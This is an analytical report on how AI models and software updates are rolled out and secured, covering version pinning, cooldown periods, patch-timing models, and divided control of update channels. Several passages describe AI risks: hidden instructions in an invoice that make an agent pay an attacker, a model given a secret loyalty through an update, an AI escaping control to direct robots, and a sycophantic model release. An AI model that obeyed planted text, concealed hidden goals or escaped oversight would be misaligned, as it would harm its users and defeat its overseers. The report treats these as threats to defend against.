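While a model's version is pinned, the supplier can still change the software around it. This includes the routing, safety screening and sampling that Anthropic may alter, and OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, which can stop a conversation for review. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI also changed its Agents API to condense long conversations in the background by default, which may increase customers' token usage and therefore their bills. Suppliers sometimes change such settings by mistake. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems in ChatGPT's "Extended" setting, and it took 25 days to restore the old level.

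A model's behavior can also depend on the interface through which a program calls it. The post *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior* reports that some fine-tuned models behaved differently when called through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. It suggests, but has not confirmed, that the interface wraps the text in markers the models hadn't seen in training. If so, a model that passes a safety test through one interface may fail it through another. A company that moves an agent from an older interface to GPT-6 Astra may have to change the model and the interface at the same time, because Astra can use tools only through the Responses interface.

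Pinning gives a customer time to compare versions, but the customer still has to compare them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to endoflife.date, a community list of software lifetimes. A company that stays on one version until that version is retired may skip several releases and face all their changes at once. FINOS's *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends contracts that let customers keep the old version until they have finished moving to the new one.

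### New versions under the UK code and the European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out what suppliers and their customers should do when a model changes. The government submitted the code to the European standards body ETSI, which used it as the basis for its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The two documents use almost the same words about model updates.

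The code and the standard both recommend that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. They also recommend that developers help the organisations running the model to evaluate changes, for example by giving them preview access through beta testing and by providing versioned interfaces. These provisions use "should", which marks a recommendation. The provisions for the company with the invoice agent use "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone following the code or the standard. The company must run evaluations again on released models that it intends to use, and must tell its users before it updates a model. A company could therefore be required to test a model even if its supplier chooses not to offer a preview.

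Neither document defines a "major" update. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle, so it might not have counted as major until the harm appeared. The new tests that the documents recommend concern security, and sycophancy isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. The documents also recommend that developers log changes to standing instructions, which would be more useful in a case like Grok's, at least for finding out afterwards what had happened. Neither document requires users' consent to any update.

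### A security fix that also changes ordinary answers

Some security weaknesses are in the model itself. Suppose researchers find that hidden text in an invoice can make the company's agent pay an attacker. There is no faulty code to correct, so the supplier retrains the model to ignore instructions in documents. The new version resists most of these attacks, but it also mishandles some legitimate invoices, for example by ignoring a genuine notice of new bank details. The supplier can't separate the security fix from the behavioural update, because both are in the same weights.

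If the company uses a moving alias, it gets the protection immediately, along with behaviour it hasn't tested. If it has pinned a version, it remains exposed until the administrator switches to the new version. Correcting a line of code might close the hole completely, but retraining may only make the attack succeed less often.

Some invented figures show how she could decide. Suppose the attack succeeds 20% of the time against the old model and 2% against the new one, and ten malicious invoices arrive each month. Switching would prevent 1.8 thefts a month on average, saving €9,000 if each theft costs €5,000. Suppose the new model also raises ordinary mistakes from 1% to 2% of 5,000 monthly invoices, and each of the 50 extra mistakes costs €40 to correct. That adds €2,000, so she should switch. With only one malicious invoice a month, the saving falls to €900, and the old model would be cheaper.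 But she doesn't know how many malicious invoices will arrive, and the number may rise once the weakness becomes public.

She may not have to choose between the two versions immediately. The company could require a person to confirm every payment to a new account, which would stop this attack with either model. Meanwhile, it could test the new model on archived invoices. If no such measure is available and the possible loss is large, it makes more sense to switch first and test afterwards, keeping the old version available for rollback.

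OpenAI made a related change in October 2025, for users' safety rather than security. It retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of mental distress and respond to them better, and began sending sensitive parts of some conversations to that model. It announced the change but did not require ChatGPT users to approve it first. That was reasonable, since a person in acute distress is poorly placed to assess a model update. But OpenAI had also released the sycophantic GPT-4o without users' approval, so the supplier's own tests matter more when users don't approve updates.

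A supplier could also respond to the invoice attack by screening documents for hidden instructions before they reach the model. The supplier could add this screen within hours, and customers could keep the pinned model version they had tested. However, the screen might also block legitimate invoices, and customers can't pin it to a version they have tested.

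## How long to wait before installing

A week's wait would have stopped the harm in more of the seven incidents than any other safeguard. Unlike a review, waiting doesn't require anyone at the company to judge the update. It works if somebody else finds the fault and the supplier or registry withdraws the release before the wait ends.

An approval queue also delays updates, so some of the protection people credit to approval may come from the delay. A timer would provide that protection with less work, and it would let the company choose the length of the delay, which in a queue depends on how busy the administrator is.

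Waiting can reveal changes in a model's behaviour too. OpenAI withdrew both the sycophantic GPT-4o and the faulty version of o4-mini within a week of release. A customer able to wait a week before switching would have received neither.

### Cooldowns in practice

Cooldowns are most common in package managers, the programs that fetch third-party packages, and in the bots that keep those packages up to date. Dependabot, a bot run by GitHub, looks for new versions and opens a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. A person or another program then accepts or rejects it. A project with a three-day cooldown and a seven-day review queue therefore waits ten days.

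Five JavaScript package managers added cooldowns within six months, starting in September 2025, according to Andrew Nesbitt's survey of such tools. The waits vary widely. The security company Snyk holds its automatic upgrade proposals for 21 days, and users can't change this. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by two hours, but doesn't delay updates from publishers it trusts, including OpenAI.

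*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option, 135 of them (9%) had adopted a cooldown. Most of these chose one general delay, and 64% of those delays were seven days. Few set different delays for large and small updates.

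The seven-day figure may come more from a tool's default than from any calculation. More than half of the projects that adopted cooldowns purely for security did so after a warning from a linter, a program that checks configuration files for mistakes. Nesbitt notes that one such linter, zizmor, warns by default about any cooldown shorter than seven days.

A cooldown can also fail to apply. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from the date the code last changed, not the date of release, so code last changed 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. Developers can bypass the setting by accident too. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that in March, a single command to install LiteLLM, typed outside a project with a cooldown, was enough to let the attackers in.

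### Patches that suppliers had to replace

Administrators delayed patches long before anyone worried much about malicious ones, because patches sometimes broke things. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, treated the decision as a balance between two risks. As time passes, other users discover a patch's defects, so it becomes less likely that a patch still on offer is bad. Meanwhile, attackers build tools for the hole it closes, so a break-in becomes more likely. The researchers advise installing the patch at the first time t when:

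p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) × e_breach

p_fail is the chance that the patch causes a failure, and p_breach is the chance of a break-in without the patch. The three costs are for recovering from a bad patch, installing the patch, and recovering from a break-in.

To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had a patch. Suppliers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the warnings about bad patches came within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. Discoveries of problems slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested installing patches at one of those times.

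The researchers acknowledge that, with only 20 bad patches, the bends could be due to chance. A patch that was later revised also wasn't necessarily harmful from the start. They counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it conflicted only with a larger update that Microsoft released four months after the patch.

A more serious gap is the lack of usable measurements of p_breach. The 10- and 30-day waits are therefore based only on the quality of patches, not on how many break-ins would happen during the wait. Ten days is far too long today for an agent that anyone on the internet can reach, because attackers may need less than a day.

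### Update strategies tested against real attacks

In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) measured the risk of installing updates late. They collected public reports on 352 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020 by 86 "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that choose particular targets. They then studied five common Windows programs: Microsoft Office, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Adobe Air and the Java runtime. For each month, they worked out which versions a company would have had under different update strategies, and whether the campaigns exploited flaws in those versions.

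| When the company installs updates | Updates installed | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All, immediately | 360 | 22–58% |
| All, after one month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only for published flaws, after one month | 44 | 61–67% |
| All, after three months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Only for published flaws, after three months | 44 | 74–76% |
| All, after seven months | 337 | 86–88% |
| Only for published flaws, after seven months | 44 | 85–86% |

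The figures are ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. The lower figure applies if updates released in the same month as an attack came before it, and the higher figure applies if they came after.

Massacci and Di Tizio (2023), in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, found that a company that had to wait a month before installing updates did about as well installing only the 12% that closed published flaws as it did installing all of them. They conclude that the standard advice to keep everything up to date is "security theatre", and call for a right not to update.

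The data support the narrower conclusion that a company loses little security by delaying or skipping updates that close no known flaw. The selective company would also have installed 44 updates instead of 360, giving it far fewer chances to install a bad release, a benefit the study didn't count. But the table doesn't support delaying security fixes. On the more favourable assumption, waiting a month raised the share of campaigns that could succeed from 22% to 58%.

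The study measures time in months, so it can't show whether a three-day delay is more dangerous than no delay. It also assumes that every campaign continues until 2020 once it begins, which inflates the number of possible successes. Its percentages apply to a company that one of these groups has decided to attack, so they don't measure how likely an attack is.

Of the 352 campaigns, 162 exploited at least one software flaw, while only five began with a supply-chain compromise. Companies facing these attackers therefore had much more reason to fear outdated software than tampered software. But the data end two months before the first infected SolarWinds update, and the balance may have changed since.

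### A simple model of the best wait

Neither study says how many days to wait for a particular update, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a new release has a chance q of being bad and would then cost the company B. Other people discover bad releases after τ days on average, and the chance that a bad one is still undiscovered falls exponentially. Meanwhile, on each day of waiting there is a chance h that attackers exploit the hole the release would close, at a cost of E. The expected loss after a wait of d days is:

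L(d) = qB·exp(−d/τ) + hEd

The first term is the remaining risk from the update, which shrinks with time, and the second is the risk from the unpatched hole, which grows. Waiting a little longer pays as long as the first term falls faster than the second rises. The best moment to install is when the two rates are equal:

(qB/τ)·exp(−d/τ) = hE

Solving for d gives the best wait:

d* = τ·ln(qB/(τhE))

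If the result is negative, the company should install immediately.

Suppose one release in 1,000 is bad, other people take a day on average to discover it, and a bad release and a break-in would each cost €100,000. These numbers are made up for illustration. The table shows the expected loss per update for two levels of danger from leaving the security hole open.

| Wait | Daily chance of exploitation 1 in 10,000 | Daily chance of exploitation 1 in 1,000 |
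|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €100 |
| 1 day | €47 | €137 |
| 2.3 days | €33 | €240 |
| 3 days | €35 | €305 |
| 7 days | €70 | €700 |
| 14 days | €140 | €1,400 |

With the less dangerous hole, the best wait is 2.3 days. The company installed the invoice agent's Friday fix after 63 hours, or 2.6 days, which carries almost the same total risk. So a weekend's delay can be close to ideal, even if the company didn't plan it. With the more dangerous hole, the best wait is zero, because each day of exposure adds as much risk as the entire update.

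A seven-day review queue does worse than the 2.3-day wait in both columns. With the less dangerous hole, it costs €70 instead of €33, and only nine cents of the €70 come from bad releases. By the seventh day, other people have discovered nearly all the bad releases, so even a perfect reviewer could save only those nine cents. The queue can pay for itself only if the reviewer finds harm that nobody else would report, such as a fault that affects only this company's invoices. She could also look for such faults during the first 2.3 days.

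The ratio qB/(hE) is the number of days of exposure that would carry as much risk as the update does initially. In the less dangerous case, it is ten days. Whatever the value of τ, the best wait can't exceed this ratio divided by e (about 2.718), or 3.7 days here. If other people find faults within hours, the company soon has little left to gain by waiting, and if they take weeks, each day's wait reveals too little to justify the exposure. A seven-day wait can be best only if the ratio is at least 19 days, so it mainly suits updates that fix nothing dangerous.

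Beattie and colleagues' rule is to install when the two risks are equal, which gives a slightly different answer. They say this minimises total risk, but in general it doesn't. With the figures for the less dangerous hole, and ignoring the cost of installation, the risks are equal after 1.7 days. The expected loss is then €35 instead of €33, so the error hardly matters here.

### What the model leaves out

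The most important omission is attacks that no practical wait would reveal. If a fifth of bad releases stay hidden for years, then with the less dangerous hole, €20 of expected loss remains however long the company waits. The best wait falls slightly, from 2.3 days to 2.1, because waiting removes less of the risk. Patient attackers are therefore a reason to add other safeguards rather than to wait longer.

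Real discovery times also don't follow the exponential curve closely. In Beattie and colleagues' sample, the average time to a warning was 64 days. An exponential curve with that average would have a median of 44 days, but the actual median was 17.5. People found many faults quickly and a few very slowly, so the first days of a wait may be worth more than the model implies, and later days less.

The model also assumes the daily danger from the open hole is constant, but the danger can jump when someone publishes a working exploit. A company that planned to wait three days should then install at once. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams developed a more detailed model for large organisations, which treats the arrival of patches as shocks to both the confidentiality and the availability of their systems. But a more detailed model needs more inputs, and a small company will struggle to estimate even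 q and h.

Rough values are enough for most decisions. If the security hole is ten times as dangerous as the company assumed, the best wait drops from two days to none, so the company should first find out what the update fixes.

### How long past attacks lasted

The best-known argument for a seven-day wait comes from the programmer William Woodruff. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes his review of ten prominent supply-chain attacks from 2024 and 2025. In eight of them, the attackers were caught less than a week after starting the attack itself. Woodruff estimated that a cooldown of a week or two would cut exposure by 80–90%. A critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), quotes his finding that 14 days would have stopped all but one of the ten attacks. Woodruff called the sample very small.

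GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. Registries withdrew several of the malicious releases within hours, including those of axios and the cryptocurrency library Solana web3.js. In September 2025, malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages stayed online for roughly two hours. Together, those packages have more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub concludes that a cooldown before installing could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases.

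GitHub doesn't say how many of the 21 attacks lasted longer than three days, so the review supports waiting over installing immediately but can't show that three days is better than one or seven. Most of the benefit of waiting may come on the first day. Heffner's *patch fast let it bake* cites the security company StepSecurity's finding that people discover most malicious releases within 24 hours. If so, the model's assumption that discovery takes one day on average is reasonable for popular packages, but a package with 50 users may get much less attention.

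Both counts also include only attacks that somebody noticed. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports on a new detection system that found 219 malicious PyPI packages missing from two major databases. Users had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months. Most of these packages tricked people into installing them by imitating the names of legitimate ones, and were not updates to software people already trusted. They still show that malicious code can remain on a public registry without anyone reporting it.

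A short wait is also nearly useless against security flaws that developers introduce by mistake. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm package version and publication of the flaw. A company that waited seven days before installing each of these releases would still have installed nearly all of the flaws.

### Security fixes that skip the wait

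Since 14 July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing an ordinary version update. It still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Projects can change this waiting period, or cooldown, or turn it off. Some package managers have their own cooldowns that could block a security update, so Dependabot overrides those in pnpm and Yarn when necessary, as Nesbitt explains.

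This rule fits the model well. For an update that fixes no security flaw, h is zero, and waiting only delays new features and repairs. For a fix to a dangerous flaw, the best wait is often zero. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, recommends cooldowns but accepts that every hour's delay to a security fix gives attackers an hour to exploit the flaw. He suggests watching release notes and security advisories (public notices that describe a flaw and the versions it affects).

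The exemption works only if somebody labels the update as a security fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) uses the term "silent fix" for a correction that comes without any link, report or discussion mentioning a vulnerability. Massacci and Di Tizio give the example of a WhatsApp update that closed a critical hole exploited by the spyware company NSO Group, but whose release note mentioned only that users could now see stickers in full size. Under a cooldown that exempts only labelled fixes, an update like that would wait with the ordinary ones, while attackers could find the hole by comparing the two versions.

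Attackers could also abuse the label. insanitybit argues that someone who has taken over a package could insert malicious code in a new version and then register a CVE for the previous one. Systems that exempt security fixes from the wait would be the first to install the malicious version. In the comments on Brockmeier's article, one reader replied that a CVE would draw attention to the malware, because security staff read the notices. Another pointed out that anyone can issue a CVE.

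Publicity would probably speed up discovery, but many customers would already have installed the release by then. A company can reduce the danger by exempting a fix from the waiting period only if someone other than the package's publisher has confirmed the flaw. It can also replace the full exemption with a wait of several hours, enough for automated scanners to examine the release. If the flaw is so dangerous that even those hours matter, the company can disconnect the affected program until the scanners have finished.

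False security fixes would have to become fairly common before companies should delay the most urgent real ones. In the model, the best wait for the more dangerous hole is zero when one release in 1,000 is bad. If attackers falsely labeled releases "urgent" so often that one "urgent" release in 200 was bad, the best wait would rise to 1.6 days. If the hole was also five times as dangerous, the best wait would return to zero.

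### Relying on people who don't wait

Paterson objects that people who use cooldowns free-ride on people who don't. Users who install a release on the first day act as unpaid testers, often without knowing it, and those who wait benefit when the testers get hacked. He accepts that waiting is modestly useful for the individual, but doesn't think a whole community can adopt it as good practice. Beattie and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2002, admitting in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it, but said they didn't expect this to happen.

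Woodruff replies that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. There is good evidence that scanners can find malware without anyone being harmed first. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, with only two false alarms a day for people to check. The security company Socket, like Koi, flagged the malicious axios release within minutes, according to Heffner.

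Scanners can't find everything, though. Users discovered both the March attack on LiteLLM and the xz backdoor. Finding faulty updates depends even more on early users, because a scanner that looks for password theft wouldn't detect that a new version doubles a customer's bill or that a model flatters people. If everyone waited three days, users would find many of these faults three days later, and nobody would have gained much. The free-rider objection is therefore fairly weak for familiar kinds of malware but stronger for mistakes and changes in behaviour.

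Woodruff also thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, because some people will always want the newest version. That answers the fairness objection only for people who choose to go first. Many others install new releases immediately because they have never heard of the setting. Dependabot's new default helps them by making them wait unless they choose otherwise. Suppliers can also choose their testers openly by installing an update on a small group of devices first.

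Paterson would move the wait to the registry. PyPI, for example, would hold each new release in an "upload queue" before offering it to the public. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the package's maintainers, so that a maintainer whose account had been hijacked would learn of a release they hadn't made. This one rule would protect everyone, including people who type an installation command by hand. Paterson would apply the same queue to the instruction files that AI agents download, because a malicious sentence in one can misdirect an agent.

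The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar. New packages usually wait 2 to 10 days before moving from its "unstable" edition to its "testing" edition, and its security team can speed up urgent fixes. Woodruff agrees that upload queues would be better than separate cooldowns, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it. When Brockmeier wrote in April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue. A registry with a queue would also have to decide which security fixes could skip it, and attackers could try to abuse that exemption too.

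### Attackers who adapt to the wait

The attackers in Woodruff's count expected their victims to update quickly. If most companies wait a week, attackers can program their malware to do nothing for eight days. insanitybit rejects the claim that cooldowns have proved effective, because nobody knows how attackers would have behaved if waiting had been normal. The SolarWinds and xz backdoors stayed hidden for much longer than a week.

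But while attackers wait, scanners can read the released code, and the real maintainer may notice the release or replace the stolen password. Attackers who want to steal credentials from thousands of companies in one night would have to disguise their malware better and risk losing their access before it becomes active. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found that 94% of the malicious packages in its sample attacked during installation, so most attackers evidently haven't had to make that effort. Cooldowns may push some of them to make it, and would then protect less well over time.

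GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. How much it helps against a compromised build system depends on how well the attackers hide. Even a one-day cooldown would have kept out LiteLLM's October release, though not SolarWinds' backdoor.

insanitybit would prefer to limit what a malicious package can do. Package managers could run each installation in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the user's files or the network, and companies could block programs from contacting servers they don't need. For the invoice agent, this would mean allowing connections only to the model's supplier and the company's mail, ordering and payment systems. Malware that woke up after eight days would then have trouble sending stolen passwords to the attackers, although it might still misuse the payment system.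 These limits work however long the attackers wait, and they don't delay any security fix.

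## Who controls the update channel

An update channel consists of the servers, signing keys and software through which a supplier can change installed systems. A company that waits a week before installing an update still depends on whoever runs the channel. Someone who took over a robot maker's channel could send harmful software to every robot the maker had sold, and could program it to stay inactive until most owners had installed it. The damage could extend well beyond the owners who accepted the update.

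### The fleet-control argument

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. Their worst cases involve robots that move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A criminal could use one to assault someone at home, and a hostile state or an AI that had escaped human control could direct many machines at once. In one scenario, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads emergency services need.

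The threat can also come from inside the supplier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how an executive could give a model a "secret loyalty", so that it appeared to serve its customers while working for him. The paper briefly notes that an update to a widely deployed model could introduce such a loyalty or remove the model's safeguards. The executive might not need many machines to seize power. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and small forces can succeed if others don't intervene.

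The argument has three premises: many devices could do serious harm, one party can change them all, and nobody independent can stop a bad change.

Few of today's devices could do what the worst cases require. RAND's "millions" include cars, drones and household robots, and Vermeer and colleagues describe the market for humanoid robots as still young. They acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Davidson and colleagues also assume AI far more capable than today's. But updates can add abilities after a device is sold. NEO's new model in January let it attempt unfamiliar tasks, so the channel that might deliver a harmful update can first make the robots more capable.

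One party also rarely controls every update channel. Robots from different makers usually have separate channels, so an attacker who took over one would reach only that maker's products. That could still be many machines, as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. Separate makers may also share a weakness. Vermeer and colleagues worry about a flaw common to many robots, and Davidson and colleagues note that if several military suppliers all relied on one developer's AI, they would still have a single point of failure. Vermeer and colleagues are especially concerned about dependence on Chinese robot makers. Buying from a domestic maker would reduce a foreign government's influence, but the maker's own executives would have the same power over the robots.

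The lack of an independent check is the easiest premise to change, because it depends on how the supplier designs the channel. Vermeer and colleagues think that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and warn that broad bans would be costly. Their paper describes how bad an attack could be but doesn't estimate how likely one is, so it gives stronger support for dividing control over powerful fleets than for keeping robots out of homes.

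Vermeer and colleagues describe robots as one "software update or hack" away from an attacker's control, but this risk doesn't support blocking updates. If owners refused updates, a flaw shared by all the robots would remain unpatched, and an attacker could exploit it without using the update channel. Vermeer and colleagues propose allowing updates only at authorised wired charging stations, partly to ensure that robots receive urgent fixes.

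### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that a file was signed with the maker's private key and hasn't been altered since. It doesn't show how the signer got the key, which source code the file came from, or whether everyone received the same file. A supplier could sign a special version for one household, and the robot there would accept it.

If a thief steals the maker's signing key, the maker can revoke it and switch to a new one. If attackers tamper with the software before the maker signs it, as they did at SolarWinds, a new key won't help. If the maker's own leaders are the threat, the signature check helps them, because a robot that accepts only the maker's signature will install whatever they send and reject a repaired version from anyone else.

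### Separate keys for separate jobs

With only one signing key, whoever holds it controls every device. The Update Framework divides the work among four roles with separate keys. A robot maker could arrange them as follows:

1. Five senior employees each keep a root key offline. Any three of them can sign the list that names the keys for the other roles and sets how many signatures each role needs. Every robot leaves the factory with the public root keys.
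2. Release managers hold the "targets" keys. They sign a list of approved update files, with the size and hash of each.
3. The holder of the "snapshot" key signs a record of which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine an old list with a new one.
4. A server holds the "timestamp" key and regularly signs a statement identifying the latest snapshot. If the robot stops receiving fresh statements, its software can detect that someone may be withholding updates.

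The robot checks the timestamp, then the snapshot, then the list of approved files, and finally the file itself. An attacker who breaks into the server gets the timestamp key but can't approve new software with it. If attackers steal fewer root keys than the number of signatures required, the maker can revoke the stolen keys. If they steal enough, the framework's designers advise assuming that the attackers have already installed malware, and call safe recovery "nearly impossible".

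Customers' devices also enforce the threshold. According to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, most projects define who may release software only in documents and account permissions. LiteLLM's staff could relax the company's rule about the office laptop during a busy week. If customers' devices had required two signatures, the staff couldn't have lowered that number without approval from the holders of the root keys.

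The protection still depends on the supplier's choices. The framework allows one key to do every job, although its designers consider this insecure. It also doesn't examine the files' contents, so it can't distinguish a good update from a bad one signed by the right people.

Uptane uses the same four roles but adds a second server. People control the Image repository, which holds the approved software and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is mostly automated and chooses which of the approved files each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer accepts a file only if the signed details from both repositories match. An attacker who takes over the Director therefore can't add their own malware. They might still choose an old or unsuitable file, so Uptane recommends that both repositories also sign a release counter and a list of compatible hardware.

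Uptane assumes that attackers won't take over both repositories. It also relies on other tools to deal with malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system.

### Two signatures out of three

Suppose three people hold targets keys, and each key has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands during a year. If the robots accept updates signed with any two of the keys, the attacker needs at least two:

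3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

The risk is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key holder. A higher threshold also makes it harder to release a fix, because more key holders have to be available. The table assumes that each key holder is available on 90% of days.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can sign | Days on which the maker can sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only key holder's | 5% | 90% |
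| Any one of three | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.01% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three key holders to approve an update is safer and more reliable than having a single key holder. Requiring all three is safer still, but the maker couldn't release an urgent fix on about one day in four.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the three risks are independent. Three colleagues may use the same password manager, rely on the same IT administrator and work for the same chief executive. In the October attack on LiteLLM, a single stolen token was enough to bypass a rule that required two accounts.

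Suppose there is a 1% chance of a single event that exposes all three keys, while the total risk to each key stays at 5%. The risk under the two-of-three rule then doubles, to about 1.5%. If all three signatures are required, the risk rises about eightyfold, from 0.0125% to about 1%. Adding more signers can't bring that risk below 1% if the same event would expose their keys too.

Key holders' availability isn't independent either. Three key holders in the same office are probably all about to go home at six on a Friday evening. Holders in different countries, with separately managed equipment, would be less likely to be away or to lose their keys at the same time.

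Davidson and colleagues consider senior insiders the most serious threat, and an executive may be able to order all three employees to sign. To guard against this, the robots would have to require an outside testing laboratory's signature as well as the maker's. Giving the laboratory one of the three keys wouldn't be enough, because the two remaining employees could still sign without it. Uptane allows rules that require several named roles to sign the same file. But the laboratory could then hold up a security fix, so it would also need staff available at weekends.

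### Independent builds

Extra signatures add little if everyone signs the same tampered file without checking it. An independent build tests whether the file matches its source code. The maker gives the code and build instructions to an outside organisation, which compiles the program on its own computers. The two then compare hashes of their compiled files. If the hashes match, both sign the file. The robots accept only files with both signatures.

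An outside builder can check an update by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but only if the same code always produces exactly the same file. Even a build date stored in the program changes the hash, so developers have to remove such differences. The outside builder also needs to get its tools separately, because two builders who use the same compromised compiler could produce identical infected files.

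An independent build would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which wasn't in the source code. It could have exposed the xz backdoor only if the second builder had started from the public repository instead of the tampered release archive. If a developer puts malicious code in the source, both builders will compile it and get matching results.

Checking a model this way is much harder. Retraining it could cost as much as the first time and usually produces slightly different weights, so the hashes wouldn't match. Davidson and colleagues suggest hashing the weights immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. Anyone who later compares the hashes can detect tampering, but not a secret loyalty that the model acquired during training.

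Auditors may need the training data to find a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. A household that can only watch and talk to its robot is in much the same position as the team that failed.

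### Public logs and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A public release log is a list of software versions that a supplier can add to but can't delete from without detection. Each entry contains a hash of the software. If devices refuse anything that isn't on the list, the supplier can't secretly send one household a special version. The supplier's staff can also watch the log for releases they didn't make.

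Apple uses a log like this for some of its AI servers. These servers handle requests that need larger models than a phone or laptop can run, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. Apple's description, as quoted by 9to5Mac, says the user's device sends data only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they are running publicly listed software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release's software and run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer.

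If the cryptographic proof works as intended, the device's check prevents a server with unlisted software from reading the user's request. But the log doesn't prevent Apple from listing a bad release. It only makes the release detectable. In a passage quoted on ComputerBase, Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if relevant updates become available. Devices could therefore use a harmful version for almost three months before outside researchers could examine it. The researchers would then have to find the problem, mostly in compiled code, which is harder to read than source code.

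Apple also supplies the phone software that checks the servers, so a phone update could weaken the check. Apple says researchers can inspect its devices too, but again they could only discover a bad change, not stop it.

Even so, a log would help the company with the invoice agent. The company can't hold back changes on its model supplier's servers, but with a similar system it could refuse to send invoices to unlisted software. If the agent later paid the wrong person, the company could find out which version had handled the invoice and ask an outside expert to examine that version.

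### Shared control compared with approval by every owner

Approval by each owner also divides control of the channel, because nobody can change every robot without the owners' agreement. But the owners decide after the supplier has published a fix, when attackers can already compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Key holders at the supplier can review the fix before publication, which doesn't lengthen the exposure window but does leave users at risk for longer if attackers already know of the flaw.

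Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in use, and two key holders spend four hours reviewing a fix before publication. If the robots then install the fix automatically, the review adds no time during which they are exposed to a published flaw. If each owner must approve the fix first, and takes 63 hours on average, the fleet spends an extra 630,000 robot-hours exposed.

The two groups can also detect different problems.

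| Problem | Several signers at the supplier | Approval by each owner |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals one signing key | The thief can't release an update alone | Owners see a valid signature |
| Attackers tamper with the build | Signers can detect it by comparing an independent build | Owners are unlikely to notice |
| A model has a secret loyalty | Auditors with the training data may find it | Owners have almost no chance of finding it |
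| The supplier removes a useful function | Signers may have approved of the change | Owners can refuse if the notice mentions it |
| A fault affects only unusual homes | Signers may not have tested for it | Owners may discover it after installation |

Having many owners decide doesn't make up for poor information. In the earlier example of an uninformative notice, an approver stopped about 4% of harmful updates. If the same share of owners refused a harmful update, 9,600 of the 10,000 robots would still install it. Even more might install it, because the owners all read the same notice and a convincing lie could deceive nearly all of them. Individual approval spreads installation over time, but a staged rollout does that too.

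The owners' right to refuse matters most when the supplier itself is the problem. Echelon's managers would presumably have signed the firmware that ended offline use, however many signatures the company required. Refusal can also help after an outside builder or a researcher reading the log raises an alarm. Being able to pause installation gives owners time to act on the warning, which may otherwise reach them after their robots have silently installed the update.

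## Update controls for the home

Households need updates to keep strangers out of their robots, but they also need some control over the maker, which can also access them. Security researchers found that both strangers and the manufacturer could get into robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, and Yarbo, which sells robotic lawn mowers.

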